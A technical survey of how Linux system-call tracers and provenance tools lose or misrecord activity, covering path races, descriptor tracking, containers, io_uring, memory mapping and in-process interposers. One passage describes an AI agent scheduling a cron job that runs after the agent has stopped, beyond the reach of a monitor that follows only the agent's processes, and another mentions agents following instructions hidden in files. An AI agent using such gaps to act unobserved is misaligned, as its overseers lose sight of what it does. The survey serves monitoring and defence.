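Copying protects the text of a path name but does not prevent the file-system races described earlier. Suppose a program asks to open "reports/latest", where "latest" is a symbolic link to Monday's report. If another process points the link at Tuesday's report before the kernel follows it, the program gets Tuesday's report even though the path name has not changed.

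To identify files more precisely, Janus resolved each name to a full path. Its user-space attempt failed, so Garfinkel's group had mod_janus copy the name and, at the same time, call the kernel's own resolution code on behalf of the monitored process. This gave the correct path for that process and removed several hundred lines from the policy program, but it did not remove the races.

The group also tried forbidding the operations that cause trouble, and found a gap each time. A ban on creating links to protected files did not cover links that already existed. A ban on creating or renaming links did not address the effect of renaming a directory. The kernel's option to reject links when opening a file checks only the last part of the path, not the directories before it.

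#### Opening one component at a time

Garfinkel solved this by breaking the operation into steps that are each safe to check. The program moves through the path one directory at a time, looking up a single name in its current directory at each step. If the name is a link, the program reads the link and follows that path in the same way. Another process can rename directories elsewhere, but it cannot change the program's current directory, so a monitor can check each step without predicting the result of a long lookup.

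Ordinary programs do not open files this way, so the monitor can force them to run the sequence of calls, replacement library functions can run it, or a proxy can make the calls instead. Each option turns one call into many. The method also fails if another thread can change the current directory. Using openat removes that weakness, but threads that share a table of open files can still replace the directory's descriptor.

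#### Restricting the kernel's lookup

Since version 5.6, Linux has been able to do much of this in one call. openat2 is an extended form of openat that lets the caller restrict how the kernel resolves a path. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* describes these options:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| RESOLVE_BENEATH | The lookup fails if any part of it leaves the starting directory. |
| RESOLVE_IN_ROOT | The kernel treats the starting directory as the root of the file system for this lookup. |
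| RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS | The lookup fails if any part of the path is a symbolic link. |
| RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS | The lookup fails on "magic links", special entries found mostly in /proc that can lead out of a container. |
| RESOLVE_NO_XDEV | The lookup fails if it crosses into another mounted file system. |
| RESOLVE_CACHED | The lookup fails unless the kernel already has every part of the path in its cache. |

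RESOLVE_CACHED is for speed. The other flags restrict which files a path can reach. The kernel applies them during the lookup that opens the file, so another process can't change the path between a separate check and the open. RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS also rejects symbolic links anywhere in the path, which closes the gap in Garfinkel's last attempt.

Directories can still move while the kernel is resolving a path. If the path contains ".." and the kernel can't verify that the lookup stayed inside the starting directory, RESOLVE_BENEATH and RESOLVE_IN_ROOT make the call fail with an error indicating that the caller can try again. A harmless program that often renames directories can therefore cause occasional failures. Getting this right is difficult even for kernel developers. FreeBSD's original version of RESOLVE_BENEATH had a bug that made it effectively insecure, and FreeBSD later replaced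 it.

The stricter options can break working software. The Linux man-pages warn that symbolic links are very common, and that a program that refuses them may stop working after a system update replaces an ordinary directory with a link. They give a similar warning about RESOLVE_NO_XDEV.

These options are meant for a trusted program, such as a proxy or supervisor, that opens paths supplied by someone else. A passive tracer gains little from them, because it doesn't choose how the traced program opens its files. The options also don't guarantee which file is opened. Even with RESOLVE_BENEATH, another process can replace one file in the permitted directory with another, so a log that has to identify the file should describe the object the kernel opened.

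### What the copy leaves out

Copying makes a record reliable only for the data that the tracer copies. Most tracers leave out some data, either because the mechanism can't access it or because recording it would add too much overhead.

#### Data that seccomp filters cannot reach

Seccomp filters can't follow pointers. This has become more of a problem as Linux has added calls such as openat2 and clone3, which take their options in a structure that the caller passes by pointer. A filter can detect that a program called openat2 but not whether it set RESOLVE_BENEATH, so an administrator can't use a filter to require that option.

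Kernel developers have discussed a remedy based on the same principle as the Janus buffer. In *Seccomp and deep argument inspection*, Edge (2020) reported that Kees Cook, who was working on new seccomp features, planned a change in which the kernel would copy the structure once, show the copy to the filter, and then use the same copy to perform the call. Sarai, who designed this style of system call, argued that filters need some form of shared copy to inspect such data.

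The plan covered only some calls, and only the top level of each structure. If a structure contained further pointers, the filter could read only the addresses, not the data stored there. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, refused to complicate seccomp to handle nested pointers, and suggested that anyone who needed this might have to accept the overhead of emulating the call. Some structures also grow with new versions of Linux, so an old filter may receive fields it wasn't written to handle. It can reject the call if any of those fields are nonzero.

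Edge thought the feature might arrive by the end of 2020. In *seccomp and pointers*, slides that cite a patch from September 2024, Sarai still presented it as an idea and called much of it "hand-wavy". Even in that design, a filter on openat2 could inspect the options but not the file name, which the program passes separately.

#### Long command lines

A tracer also has to decide how much to copy. A program that starts another with execve can pass it a long list of arguments, along with environment variables, which are named settings for the new program. eAudit records at most 32 of these arguments and variables because the kernel's safety check on eBPF programs rejected attempts to record more. Sekar and colleagues think they could record more by chaining several eBPF programs together, but left that for later. None of their benchmarks reached the limit.

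Real command lines can be much longer. If a build tool passes 50 source files to a compiler, at least 18 of the names are missing from eAudit's record. The names that remain may all be correct, so the entry can look complete. A tracer can reveal the loss by logging the true number of arguments, or at least marking the entry as cut short.

Tetragon, an eBPF-based security tool, lets users specify which arguments to log, but Sekar and colleagues found no way to make it log the list of strings passed to execve. Wang's first proposal, which was meant for enforcing rules rather than logging, limited each request to one mebibyte (about a million bytes) and left out calls that spread their data over several buffers.

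#### The contents of reads and writes

The largest omission, usually deliberate, is the data in read and write calls. eAudit, auditd and the monitoring tool sysdig record the other arguments of these calls, so a log can show that a program wrote 4,096 bytes to descriptor 5, but not what those bytes were.

The reason is the volume of data. An average eAudit record takes up 17 bytes, so including the data from that one write would make its record more than 200 times larger than average. To copy the data safely, eAudit would also have to copy it before the program could change it, on some of the most frequent calls a program makes.

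For many investigations, knowing which files and connections a program used is enough. But if a program reads a customer database and then sends data over the network, an investigator cannot tell from the log whether it sent customer records or an unrelated status message. Jain and Sekar noted that audit logs in general often lack the contents of a file or a string received from the network, and they considered it impractical to record everything that might prove useful. Their alternative was a monitor that intercepts calls as they happen and fetches only the data it needs, which works if someone knows in advance what to look for.

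## The gap between a call's arguments and its effect

A tracer can record every argument of a system call correctly without showing what the call did. The meaning of many arguments depends on state that the kernel keeps elsewhere, such as a table of open files or a current directory. The same arguments can therefore have different effects in different processes, or in one process at different times.

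### What descriptor 7 refers to

Suppose a log shows that a program wrote 200 bytes to descriptor 7. The 7 is an index into the process's table of open files, and that entry might be a file, a network connection or a pipe to another process. To find out which, an analyst has to search the log for the call that last assigned descriptor 7 before the write.

Many calls can affect what a file descriptor refers to. Programs get new descriptors from open, socket, accept and pipe, among others. They can duplicate a descriptor with dup, dup2, dup3 or fcntl, after which two numbers refer to the same open file. Calling close frees a number for reuse. A new process starts with a copy of its parent's descriptor table, so if a process writes to descriptor 7, its parent or grandparent may have opened it. Most descriptors also stay open when a process starts a new program with execve.

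Designers can easily leave out a call that creates or changes descriptors. Sekar and colleagues log such calls because an analyst can't interpret reads and writes without them. Their published list of 80 calls has dup, dup2 and dup3 but not fcntl, so a tracer that followed the list exactly would lose track of any descriptor that a program duplicated with fcntl. *TRACE* (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for tracking provenance across an organisation's computers. Its first version logged 47 system calls and also omitted fcntl. The developers added 12 more calls, including fcntl, after a red team (testers who play attackers) broke into the monitored machines during an exercise.

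A tracer that starts after the program also misses the earlier calls. Chan, Pasquier and colleagues (2019) mention in *ProvMark* that SPADE, a provenance tool that usually works from Linux audit records, can fill in some of the missing information from /proc.

### A redirected command

Shell redirection shows how much depends on duplication. Suppose a script sends its output to build.log and contains the line "sort names.txt > sorted.txt". The sort program always writes its results to descriptor 1, the conventional number for a program's output, so the shell has to make descriptor 1 refer to sorted.txt before sort starts. Suppose also that the tracer begins with a correct table but ignores duplication.

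| Step | Event | Descriptor 1 in the kernel | Descriptor 1 in the tracer's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shell creates a child process, which inherits its open files | build.log | build.log |
| 2 | The child opens sorted.txt and receives descriptor 3 | build.log | build.log |
| 3 | The child duplicates descriptor 3 onto descriptor 1 | sorted.txt | build.log |
| 4 | The child closes descriptor 3 | sorted.txt | build.log |
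| 5 | The child starts sort, which keeps the open files | sorted.txt | build.log |
| 6 | sort writes its results to descriptor 1 | sorted.txt | build.log |

The tracer logs that sort wrote to build.log, and that the child opened sorted.txt and closed it without writing. A provenance graph built from this log would show the names going to the wrong file and leave sorted.txt with no source. This mistake occurs every time the script runs, unlike a race, which produces a false entry only under certain timing.

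A tracer needs to handle fcntl as well as dup2 to track where output goes. Bash runs built-in commands such as echo without creating a child process, so it has to redirect its own output and restore it afterwards. It uses fcntl to save a duplicate of the original descriptor 1 under a higher number, and dup2 to put it back. A tracer that follows dup2 but not fcntl records the redirection correctly but has no record of what the restored descriptor refers to, so the log shows an unknown destination for everything the shell prints afterwards.

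A tool whose output shows no trace of dup may still handle duplicated file descriptors correctly. To test what a provenance tool records, Chan and colleagues compiled a small program twice, with and without a chosen system call, and compared the two graphs the tool produced. Adding dup made no difference to the graphs from SPADE or from CamFlow, which works from LSM hooks. But Chan and colleagues point out that dup changes the process's descriptors, which can affect how later calls appear. A better test of descriptor tracking would write through the duplicate and check which file the tool recorded.

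### Keeping a copy of the kernel's state

A tracer that infers the table of open files from past calls keeps its own copy of the kernel's table. That copy becomes wrong as soon as the tracer misses or misreads one relevant call, and the wrong entry stays until another call reassigns the file descriptor.

Garfinkel found this error in Janus. Janus recorded whether each socket used TCP or UDP when the program created it, and checked that record when the program asked to bind the socket to a port. The programmers had overlooked dup2, so Janus could treat a UDP socket as a TCP one and allow a binding that the policy prohibited. They were experienced Unix programmers, and several other people had read the code, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later.

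Garfinkel's group decided that asking the kernel for a socket's type whenever Janus needed it was more robust than adding code for every way of duplicating a descriptor. Garfinkel also recommends designing policies that depend on as little state as possible.

TRACE takes its data from Linux audit, whose record of a write does not name the file, so it keeps a copy of each process's descriptor table and looks up the file there. Irshad and colleagues list this as a drawback compared with in-kernel tools, which can go directly from the descriptor to the file. TRACE also labels objects "Unidentified" when it cannot determine their type. This is a sensible precaution, because an analyst can allow for an entry marked unknown but has no reason to question a wrong file name that looks normal.

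### Keeping a copy of the kernel's code

Even with an accurate copy of the state, a tracer may interpret it by different rules from the kernel's. Garfinkel's example is path canonicalisation, which means converting every name for a file into one standard full path. This looks like simple text processing, but several details make it difficult:

- A relative path depends on the current directory or, with openat, on a directory's descriptor, so the tracer needs an accurate descriptor table as well.
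- If the last part of a path is a symbolic link, some calls follow it and others don't. Opening the path normally opens the link's target, while deleting it removes only the link.
- A process can change its root directory with chroot. Two processes in the same application can then use the path "/etc/passwd" for different files.
- The kernel's rules can change in later versions, so code that once matched them may stop doing so.

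Removing ".." from a path can also change its meaning. If "current" is a link to /srv/releases/42 and a program opens "current/../settings", the kernel follows the link first, goes up one level and opens /srv/releases/settings. A tool that deletes "current/.." from the text is left with "settings" in the starting directory. TRACE's developers began removing "." and ".." from paths after their first exercise, to help analysts connect records about the same file. That helps only if the software also takes links into account.

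Containers add another difficulty because Linux namespaces give each container its own view of resources such as files and process numbers, and audit records can contain names from inside that view. *CLARION* (Chen, Irshad and colleagues, 2021) shows an audit record of a command reading the password file in a Docker container. The record gives the current directory as "/" and the file as "/etc/passwd", just as it would if the command had read the host's password file. On the host, the container's file is under /var/lib/docker. SPADE merged the two files into one, so a process in the container and a process on the host appeared to have read the same file. Chen and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the tracing tools Sysdig and LTTng.

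The audit record also contains the file's inode and device numbers, which a tool could use to tell the files apart. However, Linux can reuse an inode number after someone deletes a file, so an analyst using old logs still needs to know when each file had its number.

CLARION, an extension of SPADE for containers, recovers the full path by tracking how container software sets up a new root. The software moves into the container's directory and then makes that directory the root with pivot_root or chroot. CLARION records the directory and adds it to the front of every path that the process and its descendants use. This needs no change to the kernel, and its developers confirmed that Docker, rkt and LXC all follow the pattern. But CLARION again maintains its own copy of kernel state, which is correct only as long as container software keeps working this way.

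### When a tracer can ask the kernel

To avoid both kinds of copying, Garfinkel recommends using the kernel's own state and code. Janus did this for socket types and path names. It helped that Janus held the calling thread during each query, so the thread could not make another call before the answer came back.

A passive tracer often can't look up what a call's arguments refer to before the program's state changes. Suppose a logging process receives a record of a write to descriptor 7 and looks up 7 in /proc. By then, the program may have exited, or closed the file and reused the number. The lookup can only show what descriptor 7 refers to now, which may differ from what it referred to during the write. An analyst who reads the log a week later can't do the lookup at all.

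Chen and colleagues had to solve this problem for process numbers. A process in a container has one number inside the container and another on the host. In their example, a shell with host number 2976 creates a child, and the call returns the child's number inside the container, 10. The child's own records use its host number, 3030. SPADE therefore drew the child as two processes, and the one that did the work had no link to its parent.

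The group considered several ways to match the numbers. Polling /proc would have been too slow, and the timestamps in the audit log were too imprecise to match each child with the call that created it. The parent number in the child's records sometimes referred to the wrong process. They finally wrote a kernel module that converts the number with the kernel's own function as soon as the call returns. The complete system, which also handles files and network addresses, added less than 5% overhead.

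An eBPF tracer also runs inside the kernel at the time of the operation, and can follow the kernel's data structures from a descriptor to the open file. It can call only the few functions that the kernel provides for eBPF programs, so it can't reuse kernel code as freely as a module can. At an LSM hook it often doesn't need to, because the object itself is available there. If the tracer can't identify the object at the time of the operation, it has to log every call that affects the meaning of later ones, and the analysis may be wrong if any of those calls are missing.

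### Attempts and successes

A record made on entry to a system call shows what the program requested. The request may still fail because the file does not exist, the user lacks permission, or a security module such as SELinux refuses it. Houssel and colleagues consider refused attempts useful evidence of what an attacker tried to do, but argue that a provenance graph should contain only events that happened. If the graph included a refused read, it would show data reaching a process that never received it.

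A tracer needs the return value, or a record made after the kernel's decision, to tell successful calls from failed ones. It also needs the return value to track descriptors. When a program opens a file, the arguments contain the file's name, but only the return value shows which descriptor the kernel assigned.

Recording a function's result can change which design has the lowest overhead. In Houssel and colleagues' file-creation test, an eBPF program attached to the entry of the kernel function that calls the LSM hook added 7.01% to processor time, slightly less than a program at the hook itself. Recording the function's result as well raised the first program's overhead to 10.01%, more than that of the program at the hook.

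For important calls such as execve, kill and setuid (which changes the user a process runs as), Sekar and colleagues' tracer eAudit logs the entry and exit separately, so that the request is on its way to storage before the call finishes. For more frequent or less sensitive calls, it makes one combined record at exit.

A log of only successful calls can miss the first signs of an attack. Chan and colleagues tested whether three monitoring tools would record a refused call, in which an ordinary user tried to replace /etc/passwd by renaming another file over it. SPADE recorded nothing, because its default audit rules select only successful calls. CamFlow can in principle record some refusals, but didn't record this one. OPUS recorded the attempt and the return value that marked it as a failure, but it relies on C library wrappers, which a hostile program can bypass. These results are for 2019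 versions with default settings, and an administrator could write audit rules that include failures.

Recording a call only when it returns can also put events in a misleading order. The vfork call creates a child process and pauses the parent while the child runs. Linux audit reports each call when it returns, so the child's first actions appear in the log before the vfork call that created it. As a result, SPADE drew the child with no connection to its parent.

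Return values also need interpretation. A successful call may change nothing. When Chan and colleagues' test program set its group identity to the value it already had, SPADE, which looks for changes in that value, didn't record the call. A call that returns an error may still have an effect later. For example, a program can start a network connection without waiting for it to complete. The connect call then returns an error code meaning the connection is in progress, and a tracer that discards every failed call will miss the connection if it later succeeds.

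### Work done through other processes

Sometimes one process performs an operation on behalf of another, and the log records the operation accurately but lists it under the process that performed it. Garfinkel calls these indirect paths to a resource, and found that monitoring tools often overlook them even when they guard the direct calls carefully.

One indirect path is descriptor passing. A process can open a file and send the descriptor to another process through a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on the same machine. The receiver can then read the file without having opened it. One legitimate use is in a browser, which can keep the process that displays web pages away from the file system and pass it only the files it needs. In the log, however, one process opens the file and another reads from a number with no recorded origin. The number arrives in a control message that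 the call's arguments refer to only by pointer, so recording the raw arguments doesn't reveal it.

A tracer can account for a descriptor received from another process by reading the control message, by using the LSM hook that Linux calls when a process receives a descriptor, or by identifying the file again at each read. Garfinkel notes that when a monitor applies a separate policy to each process, a process that can read confidential files and another that can use the network can cooperate to leak data, even though neither has both permissions.

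A program can also obtain a file's contents indirectly, through a service process. Many programs get user account information from nscd, a background service that reads the account files and answers requests over a socket. The log correctly shows nscd reading the password file and the requesting program only communicating over a socket. A search for every process that opened the password file will find nscd but not the program that requested the information.

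The delay between request and action can be much longer. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that writes a script and schedules it with cron, the standard Linux service for running jobs at set times. An hour later, when the agent may no longer be running, cron starts the script. The kernel correctly records cron as the source of the new process, so a monitor that follows only the agent and its descendants misses everything the script does.

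If the tracer covers the whole machine, a provenance graph can connect the agent to the job cron starts through the schedule file, which the agent wrote and cron later read. But a service that works for many clients creates too many connections, because graph-building tools usually assume that anything a process outputs may depend on everything it has read so far. If ten programs schedule jobs, all ten may appear responsible for every job that cron starts. Irshad and colleagues call this dependence explosion.

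They reduced it by dividing a program's execution into units. In a study of more than 100 open-source applications, they found that long-running programs commonly spend most of their time in a loop that handles one request on each pass. TRACE treats each pass as a unit and connects an output only to the inputs of the same unit, or of units that depend on one another. This requires changes to the monitored program, because the kernel can't detect where one pass ends and the next begins. TRACE's early method increased Firefox's running time by an average of 452% on three browser benchmarks, which later versions cut to 18%.

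### Scripts and interpreters

The launch record for a Python script contains a command such as "python3 report.py", which identifies the interpreter and the script file but not the instructions in the script. Python reads those from the file like any other data, and most tracers don't log the contents of reads. If someone later edits or deletes report.py, an investigator can't use the log to recover the version that ran.

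Some launch records contain even less information. If a program sends code to Python through a pipe, the command contains no script name. A notebook server starts Python once and sends it many pieces of code, so one launch record may cover a whole day's work. Document viewers can have the same problem. The launch record for ghostscript, a helper program that Janus confined, shows which PostScript document it opened but not the instructions in that document.

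The script's effects on files and connections still appear in the log. In one of the TRACE exercises, the red team wrote Python scripts to a machine and used them to collect network information and send out the password file. TRACE's data contained every stage of the attack, and two of the three teams analysing it detected each stage. The analysts did not need the scripts' text to see that the password file had left the machine.

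The missing text matters more when the important event is a calculation. A script that reads a list of payments and writes a corrected list may make the same system calls whether its corrections are right or wrong. Program names are also less informative, since a rule that allows python3 allows any Python script.

An administrator can keep a copy of each script when it runs. Python's audit hooks can also report events inside the interpreter, such as the compilation of new code. But the hooks run in the same process as the script, so hostile code may be able to interfere with them.

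### Object, actor and purpose

People who work on monitoring describe several of these problems as a "semantic gap". The missing information can be which object a call affected, which actor was responsible for it, or what its purpose was, and each requires different evidence.

The kernel has to find the right file or connection to perform an operation, so a tracer that records the object's identity at that moment doesn't need to reconstruct it. Tools can still present that identity differently. When Chan and colleagues renamed a file, SPADE's graph linked the old name to the new one, while CamFlow added the new name to the file object and left the old name out of that part of the graph. An analyst searching for the old name would find the rename in SPADE's result but not in CamFlow's.

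The kernel can reliably identify the process that made a call, its parent and its user account, but not the client that a service was working for. To help with this, Linux audit records the user who originally logged in, even if a process later switches to another account. But in both container records that Chen and colleagues print, this field holds the value for "not set", as is normal for processes started by a background service. The process name can also mislead. When the red team took control of Firefox by altering its memory, TRACE did not record the takeover, and the attackers' next actions appeared under Firefox's name.

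Kernel data cannot show why a program made a call. *AgentSight* (2025), a paper on monitoring AI agents, uses "semantic gap" to mean the distance between what an agent intends and the system actions it takes. Deleting a directory of old logs may be routine maintenance or an attempt to destroy evidence, and Bao and colleagues point out that whether adding a cron job is harmless or malicious depends on the request behind it. For an AI agent, that request is usually a message in ordinary language sent over an encrypted connection, so a system-call trace contains at most the encrypted bytes. Even a readable copy shows only what someone asked for, and the agent may have acted for another reason, such as misunderstanding the request or following instructions hidden in a file.

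## Activity that produces no matching system-call record

On Linux, operations often don't make their own system calls, though people who read system-call logs often assume they do. A program that did 50 reads may therefore not leave 50 read entries. One call can start many operations, a program can change a file by writing to its own memory, and a few calls never enter the kernel. Some tracers also miss ordinary calls because they start after the program does or because the program accidentally switches them off.

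An audit rule can fail to match the system call it was written to record. 64-bit Linux can run 32-bit programs, whose system calls are numbered differently. According to the manual page *auditctl(8)*, if a rule names a call but no architecture, the kernel applies the 64-bit number to both kinds of program. In a 32-bit program, that number may belong to another call, so the log can omit the call the administrator wanted and include an unrelated one. The manual recommends two rules, one for each architecture.

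### io_uring's two queues

io_uring is a Linux interface through which a program queues many operations in shared memory instead of making one system call for each. The program first makes a call to set up two queues that it shares with the kernel. It describes each operation in the submission queue, for example "read 4,096 bytes from this file into this buffer". The kernel carries out the operation and puts the result in the completion queue, where the program collects it.

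The program normally calls io_uring_enter to tell the kernel that requests are waiting, and one call can submit a whole batch. In a mode called SQPOLL, a kernel thread keeps checking the submission queue, so the program doesn't have to make any call. In tests reported in *uringscope* (Chowdhury, 2026), one program submitted requests one at a time and made 28.6 million calls, while another used SQPOLL and performed 1.46 million operations a second without calling io_uring_enter. The number of operations therefore can't be inferred from the number of calls in a log.

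The tracing utility strace decodes the calls that set up the queues but does not read the queues. A 2020 message on its mailing list reported this gap, and Chowdhury found it still open in 2026. In Chowdhury's tests, strace cut throughput by 93 to 97%, but by only 0.2% under SQPOLL, because there it had almost nothing to intercept. An eBPF program at system-call entry does not see the queued operations either. Reading the submission queue from there would be unsafe, because the monitored program can write to that memory at any time, which reintroduces the argument race.

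io_uring also complicates the tracking of file descriptors. A program can register files with a ring (a pair of queues) and then refer to each by its position in the ring's own list. A tracer that knows only the process's table of open files can't tell which file such a request concerns.

### What audit and LSM hooks still record

Queued requests can be observed again when the kernel starts work on them. In 2021 Paul Moore, who maintains the Linux audit subsystem, wrote a patch that gave io_uring operations their own type of audit record. The kernel produces this record for requests to open a file, connect to another machine or accept a connection, but not for reads, writes or splice, which moves data between files and pipes. The record contains the operation's number, its result and the process and user IDs, but not the raw arguments included in an ordinary system-call record.

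Kernel developers have to decide for each new operation whether audit should record it. In June, Robaina (2026) posted a patch to exclude from auditing a newer kind of network read that had not been marked for exclusion. Moore approved the patch but corrected the suggestion that audit tracks only the creation of files and sockets, noting that it is also meant to track connections and writes sent without a connection.

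Administrators have to request audit records of io_uring operations separately, because audit keeps its io_uring rules in their own list. An ordinary rule for openat does not match a request to open a file through io_uring (trackr.live, *io_uring Reads Your Files and Opens Sockets Without Calling the Syscalls*). An audit configuration written before io_uring existed can therefore miss every file opened this way, even when it works as intended.

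Tracers that use LSM hooks need less adaptation to cover io_uring. Opening a file through io_uring runs the same internal code as an ordinary open call, and io_uring's main network requests reach the same hooks as their system-call equivalents, so a tracer at those hooks records these operations whether they come through io_uring or a system call.

However, the identity attached to a request can be misleading. A ring takes its credentials (the user identity and privileges that the kernel checks) from the process that created it. If that process shares the ring, another process can submit requests that run with the creator's credentials. *[RFC PATCH 7/9] lsm,io_uring* proposed two additional hooks so that security modules could control this. It is safest to log both the process that owns the ring and the credentials the request ran with.

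### Reconstructing requests with uringscope

The kernel also has about 18 tracepoints that mark stages of an io_uring request. Each records only one step, such as a request moving to a worker thread. Chowdhury's tool, uringscope, uses eBPF programs to combine these records into a history of each request.

A request can complete immediately, wait until its file or connection is ready, or go to a pool of worker threads because it would otherwise block the program. uringscope identifies each request by the address of its io_kiocb, the kernel's internal object for the request. This address stays the same from submission to completion. On some older kernels, not every tracepoint supplies the address, so the tool has to use the ring and a label that the program chooses. This is less reliable because programs reuse labels.

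Two features of io_uring make it harder to match completions to submissions. First, one request can produce many results, such as a server's single request to accept every incoming connection, so uringscope keeps the request open after the first result. Second, under SQPOLL, the kernel's polling thread handles submission, so a tool that selected events by the thread running at the tracepoint could miss the program's requests. uringscope instead records which process created each ring and selects events by ring. When it attaches to a running program, it reports how many completions it can't match to a submission.

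Kernel developers don't promise to keep these tracepoints stable. They have renamed the submission tracepoint and moved some of the data, and Linux 6.17 changed the arguments of the completion tracepoint. An earlier tool, uring-trace, supports only Linux 6.1 to 6.7, while uringscope supports 5.15 to 6.17, although it provides only counts on 5.15. It includes alternative versions of the affected eBPF programs and chooses among them when it starts. Adapting it to the 6.17 change took about 40 lines of code.

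Chowdhury's headline overhead, 0.7 to 9.9% of throughput, applies when the disk is the bottleneck:

| Workload | uringscope, aggregate mode | perf, recording the same tracepoints |
|---|---|---|
| Writes flushed to disk | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Reads that bypass the file cache | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Reads through an empty file cache | 9.9% | 13.3% |

The loss rose to 31.9% when the processor was the bottleneck, at about 810,000 operations a second. These figures are for aggregate mode, which keeps counts and summaries of delays. Recording an entry for every request requires trace mode, for which the loss was 49.5% in the processor-bound test.

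The matching worked well. In the heaviest test, uringscope recorded 36,838,423 submissions and 36,838,148 completions, and the remaining 275 requests were still in progress when it detached. But Chowdhury designed it for engineers investigating slow storage. It stores each request's type, process and memory buffer but not the file's name, so a security log would still need an LSM hook or another source to identify it.

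### Where io_uring is off by default

Many platforms avoid the problem by blocking io_uring altogether. Docker's default seccomp profile blocks all three io_uring calls. According to Docker's documentation, this is because of vulnerabilities that let programs break out of containers, so better monitoring is a side effect. The block was already in place in Docker Engine 25.0.4, according to a bug report from the time, *io_uring is blocked by the default seccomp profile*. The default profile of containerd, a container runtime that Docker uses, blocks the same calls.

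Podman, an alternative to Docker, seems to do the same. In *testenv*, osmith imported Podman's default profile into a telecoms project so that the next change could enable io_uring for its tests. Lix, a package manager, blocks io_uring in its build sandbox. Lix's *Block io_uring in the Linux sandbox* explains that the sandbox could not allow only some io_uring operations, and that Linux kept adding new ones.

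Chowdhury notes that Google has disabled io_uring across its own servers. The site trackr.live, a weaker source because it is anonymous, adds that Google disabled or restricted io_uring in ChromeOS and for Android apps after about 60% of one year's submissions to Google's kernel exploit reward programme involved it.

An administrator can change these defaults. Docker lets users supply a different profile or run a container without one. Databases and storage engines that use io_uring for speed often run directly on a server or in a virtual machine, where a container's profile doesn't apply. An investigator should therefore check whether the traced program could create a ring. If it couldn't, an attempt to set one up appears as a failed system call, and a program that also supports ordinary calls can continue with those.

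Blanket bans on io_uring may also become less common. In *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions*, Axboe (2026) explains that seccomp works for calls whose number and arguments describe the operation, so container software could do little with io_uring except disable it. Axboe, who maintains io_uring, then wrote filters that can allow or refuse individual operations. Thorsten Leemhuis confirmed that they were merged for Linux 7.0.

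Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, describes io_uring filters that run after the kernel has copied a request's data, so they inspect the same copy the operation will use. They can therefore check the path-lookup options passed to openat2, which a seccomp filter cannot do for the ordinary system call. Child processes inherit the filters and can only make them stricter. But a filter that allows an operation does not record it, so a container that starts permitting io_uring with these filters also needs a tracer that covers io_uring operations.

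### Memory-mapped files

A program can read and change a file without making a system call for each access. It first calls mmap to have the kernel make the file's contents available at a range of memory addresses. The program's first access to a page in that range may cause a page fault, which pauses the program while the kernel supplies the data. After that, the program reads and writes the page like any other memory. If the mapping is shared, the kernel later saves the changes to the file.

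Closing a file descriptor does not remove a memory mapping of the file, which lasts until the program unmaps it, replaces itself with another program or exits. Suppose an accounting program opens ledger.db, maps it, closes the descriptor and changes a balance through the mapping an hour later. The log shows the open, map and close calls but no write. An analyst who takes the close as the end of the program's access will date the change wrongly or blame another process.

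A system-call trace can still show what the program could have read or changed through a mapping, and when, but not what it did read or change. The arguments to mmap show which part of the file the program mapped, whether it could write there, and whether changes would reach the file or stay in a private copy. The program can change a mapping's permissions later with mprotect, so the tracer must record that call too.

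The Linux audit subsystem's file watches examine the access that a program requests when it opens a file. They leave out read and write calls, which would overwhelm the log. A program can't create a shared, writable mapping unless it opened the file for writing, so a watch for writes also catches files that the program changes through such a mapping. However, the watch also reports programs that request write access and never use it.

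Recording page faults, which Sysdig can do according to Houssel and colleagues, gives a little more detail. However, a fault normally marks only the first access to a page, and the kernel may supply neighbouring pages at the same time, so later accesses to any of these pages leave no event. LSM hooks record the creation of a mapping but not necessarily its end. Linux 4.3 had no hook for unmapping memory or detaching from shared memory, according to an analysis that Houssel and colleagues cite.

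Shared memory is harder to represent in provenance graphs. Two processes that map the same region can exchange data for hours after the calls that set it up. A cautious graph has to include possible data flows in both directions for that whole time, which is another source of dependence explosion.

### Calls that stay in user space

Programs read the clock so often that Linux lets them do it without entering the kernel. The kernel places a small library called the vDSO in each process's memory, along with the data its functions need. A program that reads the time through this library makes no system call, so a tracer in the kernel has nothing to record.

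For most investigations, the lack of a record for vDSO calls is harmless, because these functions don't open files or send data. It matters for tools that run several copies of a program side by side and compare them, since each copy has to receive the same time. A tracer can disable the vDSO when the program starts, so that the program makes ordinary system calls instead.

### Interposers inside the traced process

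Some newer interposers avoid the overhead of ptrace by running inside the traced program. They replace the processor instruction that makes a system call with a jump to their own code. This lets them catch calls that bypass the C library, which older library wrappers missed.

zpoline does this with a neat trick. On x86-64 processors the system-call instruction is only two bytes long, too short to hold the address of the monitor. zpoline replaces it with a two-byte instruction that jumps to the address held in a certain register. That register already contains the system-call number, usually below 500, so the program lands near the start of its memory, where zpoline has placed code that leads to the monitor.

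zpoline looks for instructions to replace when the program loads. A later tool, lazypoline, waits until the program makes a call. It uses Syscall User Dispatch, a Linux facility that interrupts the program with a signal at each system call, to find the instruction, and then rewrites it so that later calls take the faster route.

Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025), in *Clair Obscur*, audited both tools by studying their designs and code and writing test programs. They also built a competing tool, K23, so they had an interest in finding faults, but most of the faults follow directly from how the two interposers work.

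Both tools miss the system calls a program makes as it starts. They rely on LD_PRELOAD, an environment variable that makes Linux load an extra library, and they can't intercept anything until that library is running. Even `ls` makes more than 100 system calls before then. Both tools also miss calls that use the vDSO. zpoline misses system calls from code that the program generates or loads later, which is common in software with plug-ins or a just-in-time compiler.

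Ordinary software can switch off interposers that are loaded through LD_PRELOAD. A program can start another with an empty set of environment variables, often for tidiness or safety. The new program then lacks the LD_PRELOAD setting and runs without the interposer. Gómez Moreno and colleagues first noticed this when a utility they had written to check interposition disabled it by accident. The parent's log may look complete even though the child has no entries. With lazypoline, the traced program can also turn off the kernel facility that the interposer depends on.

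The tools can also rewrite the wrong bytes. x86-64 instructions vary in length, and the two bytes of a system-call instruction can occur by chance inside a longer instruction or in data stored among the code. zpoline can rewrite these bytes as if they were a real call and damage the program. lazypoline avoids this in normal operation, but an attacker who already controls the program's execution could cause the same error. lazypoline also rewrites code while other threads may be running it, so a thread could execute a half-rewritten instruction.

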